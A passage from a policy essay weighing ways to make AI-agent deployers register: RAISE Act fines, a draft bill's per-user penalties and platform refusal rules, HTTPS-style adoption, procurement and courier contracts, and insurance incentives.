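Under the RAISE Act, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Such enforcement may work for a handful of famous companies that the state already knows, but it's much harder to fine thousands of shops that nobody has identified. If an unregistered shop had a 1 percent chance of a £5,000 fine each year, the expected annual cost would be £50, probably less than four hours' staff time. There is also no clear evidence from government registers that a legal duty alone raises coverage.

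Warner's draft would count each affected user as a separate violation, so fines would grow with the number of users affected. This would give large providers a strong reason to comply, but would barely affect someone who runs an agent alone.

Refusing service to unregistered agents is better supported by evidence. Chan and colleagues describe how HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, became the norm without a central enforcer. Browsers warned people about sites that lacked it, search engines and other organisations promoted it, and Let's Encrypt automated getting certificates. The comparison is encouraging because a few companies also handle much of the web's agent traffic. But website owners benefit directly from HTTPS because it protects their own visitors, whereas a registry entry mostly benefits strangers, so deployers would need another incentive to register.

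Warner's draft rewards registration with access to large platforms. A platform could turn away an agent whose provider hadn't registered, but wouldn't have to, and a shopping site that wanted the sale might let it in. Platforms could also use refusal to keep out rivals. The draft therefore requires a platform that refuses an agent on security grounds to give reasons, allow time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days) and accept an appeal to the FTC. Any registry that relies on refusal would need similar rules, or small developers could lose their business over a disputed form.

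Requiring registration in government procurement would reach companies that want government customers. The EU already bars public authorities from using high-risk systems that are missing from its database, but that rule is too new to show results. Private contracts could reach further. The courier, which delivers for thousands of shops, could require each one to register any agent that uses its tracking page. A shop that refused would lose its deliveries, and the courier would already have its name and address. *IDs for AI Systems* similarly says that large companies could spread the use of identifiers by avoiding agents without them. Contracts wouldn't reach the hobbyist, who has no account with the courier.

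Insurers could encourage registration by charging less to cover registered agents, or by checking the registry before paying a claim and refusing to pay for damage by unregistered ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions insurance as one way to make businesses willing to deal with agents, but there's no evidence yet that it gets deployers to register. It also wouldn't affect deployers who don't buy insurance, and they may be the careless ones.
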